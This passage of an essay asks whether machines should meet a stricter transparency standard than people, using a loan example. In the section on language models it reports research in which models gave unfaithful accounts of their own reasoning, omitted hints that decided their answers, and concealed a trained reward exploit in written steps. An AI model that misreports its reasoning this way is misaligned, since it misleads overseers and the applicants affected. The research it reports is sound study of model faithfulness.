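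The first premise is therefore well supported if it means that people are often wrong about why they decided something, but less so if it means that people and neural networks are equally opaque, since none of these studies compared the two.

### Reasons to ask more of machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of transparency using the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. The sensor failed, and the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That explanation leaves out the fact investigators most needed, that one faulty sensor could bring down the plane.

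Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that people's behaviour sometimes needs this sort of explanation too, as when a neurological disorder makes somebody swear involuntarily. But scientists can seldom trace a human decision to the brain's structure, whereas engineers can often at least try to trace a machine's output to its design. Engineers also chose that design, so they are more responsible for what the machine does than for what other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh therefore argue against the third premise, concluding that machines should meet a stricter standard by default, although serious drawbacks could override it.

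They have a good point about investigators and engineers, but a weaker one about applicants, who mostly want to know which facts counted against them. The case also has little to do with machine learning. Engineers wrote the stability system's rules, so they could look up what it did with the sensor's signal, which nobody can do with a large network.

Their other argument concerns the fourth premise. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures and combines its input values into quantities such as

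x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x stands for the colour of a pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. It might be true that the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture the same change might make no difference. On Dennett's account, attributing a belief to a system is legitimate only if it helps to predict what the system will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that such a network has no reasons anyone could report, and that people must fall back on explaining its design.

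The first half of this is convincing for pixels but less so for the hidden-layer loan model, where income, debt and missed payments have meaning even though unit A does not. The applicant can use the fact that one fewer missed payment would have been enough to get the loan. The second half seems to overstate how much explaining the design would help, because if nobody knows what a quantity represents, the explanation may only restate the formula.

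Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest in a footnote that people also differ from machines in having a right to privacy. A lender would wrong its loan officers if it made them have brain scans after every refusal, even if the scans worked, but it wrongs nobody by inspecting a model's weights. This difference also counts against the third premise, and it would hold even if people and machines were equally opaque.

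A different reply is that giving a reason for a past decision also commits a person to following it in future. If an officer refuses an applicant for having missed two payments, and next week approves a similar applicant who has missed three, colleagues will call the officer inconsistent. Most people try to avoid that, so the reason they gave starts to influence their decisions, even if it had nothing to do with the original one. A post-hoc explanation of a loan model doesn't influence the model in this way. If it wrongly attributes refusals to age when the model relies on ethnicity, it will still be wrong next year unless a programmer intervenes. This challenges the first premise because it implies that people's explanations can become more accurate over time without anyone correcting them.

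Later choice-blindness experiments support part of this. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about how they had rated a policy statement. Many accepted the feedback, and their attitudes shifted toward the false rating. The shift could last a week, especially if they had given reasons for that rating.

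But commitment does little for the applicant who has already been refused. If the officer really objected to the applicant's appearance, the applicant still has a false explanation, however faithfully the officer applies it to the next person. Commitment may not even stop appearance from affecting later decisions. An officer could refuse everybody who has missed two payments and still be harsher on badly dressed applicants in borderline cases. And colleagues can only object to inconsistencies they see, so the argument works better for a court that publishes its judgments than for a bank where each officer works alone.

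People may also find one another easier to predict because they have similar minds. A manager who has worked late on a Friday knows that a tired officer may skim a file, but would be unlikely to guess that an image classifier relies on a note in the margin of an X-ray. This is also an objection to the first premise, since people who cannot describe their own thinking can still be transparent enough for a manager to plan around their mistakes.

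But the evidence suggests that people overrate this ability. In the face experiment, 84% of the participants who noticed nothing believed that they would have noticed the kind of switch they had just missed. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), they think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

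One solid advantage of studying human decisions is that people have similar minds, so findings about some people often apply to others. Psychologists who study anchoring or stereotyping in a few hundred people learn something about loan officers they have never met. Findings about one neural network may not apply to its successor, or even to the same network after an update.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

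When Zerilli and colleagues wrote in 2018, a model's explanation normally came from a separate method. A language model can write its own explanation, in the same sentences a loan officer would use. This seems to be just what the fourth premise requires, provided the explanations are faithful.

Circuit tracing has exposed a small example of a model giving an unfaithful explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one path in the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human explanations, since the model gave a plausible account of how addition is done rather than of what it had done. It had presumably learned that account from text written by people.

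Reasoning models might do better, because developers train them to write out a chain of steps before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written steps mentioned the hint.

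Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, averaged over six kinds of hint. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The written steps that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they tried, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. A developer who read only the written steps would have seen arguments for the wrong answers and little sign that the hint had led to them.

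Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models. Chen and colleagues also point out that the questions did not require written steps. If a model needs the steps to solve a problem, it is harder for them to leave out what determined the answer. So the study is good evidence that written reasoning can omit something decisive, but weaker evidence that it usually does so on long, difficult tasks.

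In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues used their lens to look inside models and showed that a developer can sometimes detect what a model's answers conceal. They tested this on models trained to misbehave, so the result does not show how often ordinary models conceal things.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The 25% and 39% are how often a model mentioned something that had influenced it, so they aren't directly comparable with the 13% and 26% from the face experiment, which are how often people noticed that someone had swapped their choice. The shop experiment is a closer match, because position influenced the choice and the question was whether anyone would mention it. Nobody did, so the models did better on that comparison.

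However, on Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people should be fairly good at reporting a cause that is both noticeable and plausible. Position on a table is not a reason to prefer one of several identical pairs of stockings, so it is not surprising that nobody thought of it. The models often left out causes that were noticeable and plausible, such as a professor's opinion stated in the question, which is a respectable reason to choose an answer. A fair test would give people the same questions and hints.

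Stating a reason also commits a model differently from a person. A model's earlier text is part of the input for its next words, so a reason it states can affect the rest of a conversation, but normally not what it tells the next customer. Someone used to dealing with people may assume that a bank's chatbot will keep to the policy it has just explained, but nothing makes it do so.

These differences affect how a lender could check a stated reason:

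| Check | Loan officer | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the decision with one fact changed | Difficult, because the officer remembers the case | Easy, and the lender can do it thousands of times |
| Look inside for the cause | Not possible in practice | Partly possible for someone with the weights |
| Compare the reason with later decisions | Possible, and criticism may change the officer's behaviour | Possible, but somebody has to change the model or its instructions |
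| Guess the likely mistakes from one's own experience | Sometimes works | Unreliable |

The first row matters most for the double-standard argument. Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications and write the refusal letters, and one letter gives two missed payments as the reason. The lender can rerun that application many times with only the place of birth changed. If most of the refusals turn into approvals, the letter left out something important. To test its loan officers, the lender would have to send matched applications to many of them and compare the averages. The comparison could show that the officers discriminate as a group, but not why one of them refused this applicant.

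Zerilli and colleagues could accept a demand for such tests, since the tests do not require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. But the demand still holds the machine to a higher standard than the officer. The justification is the one Günther and Kasirzadeh gave, that the lender can meet the higher standard with little effort.
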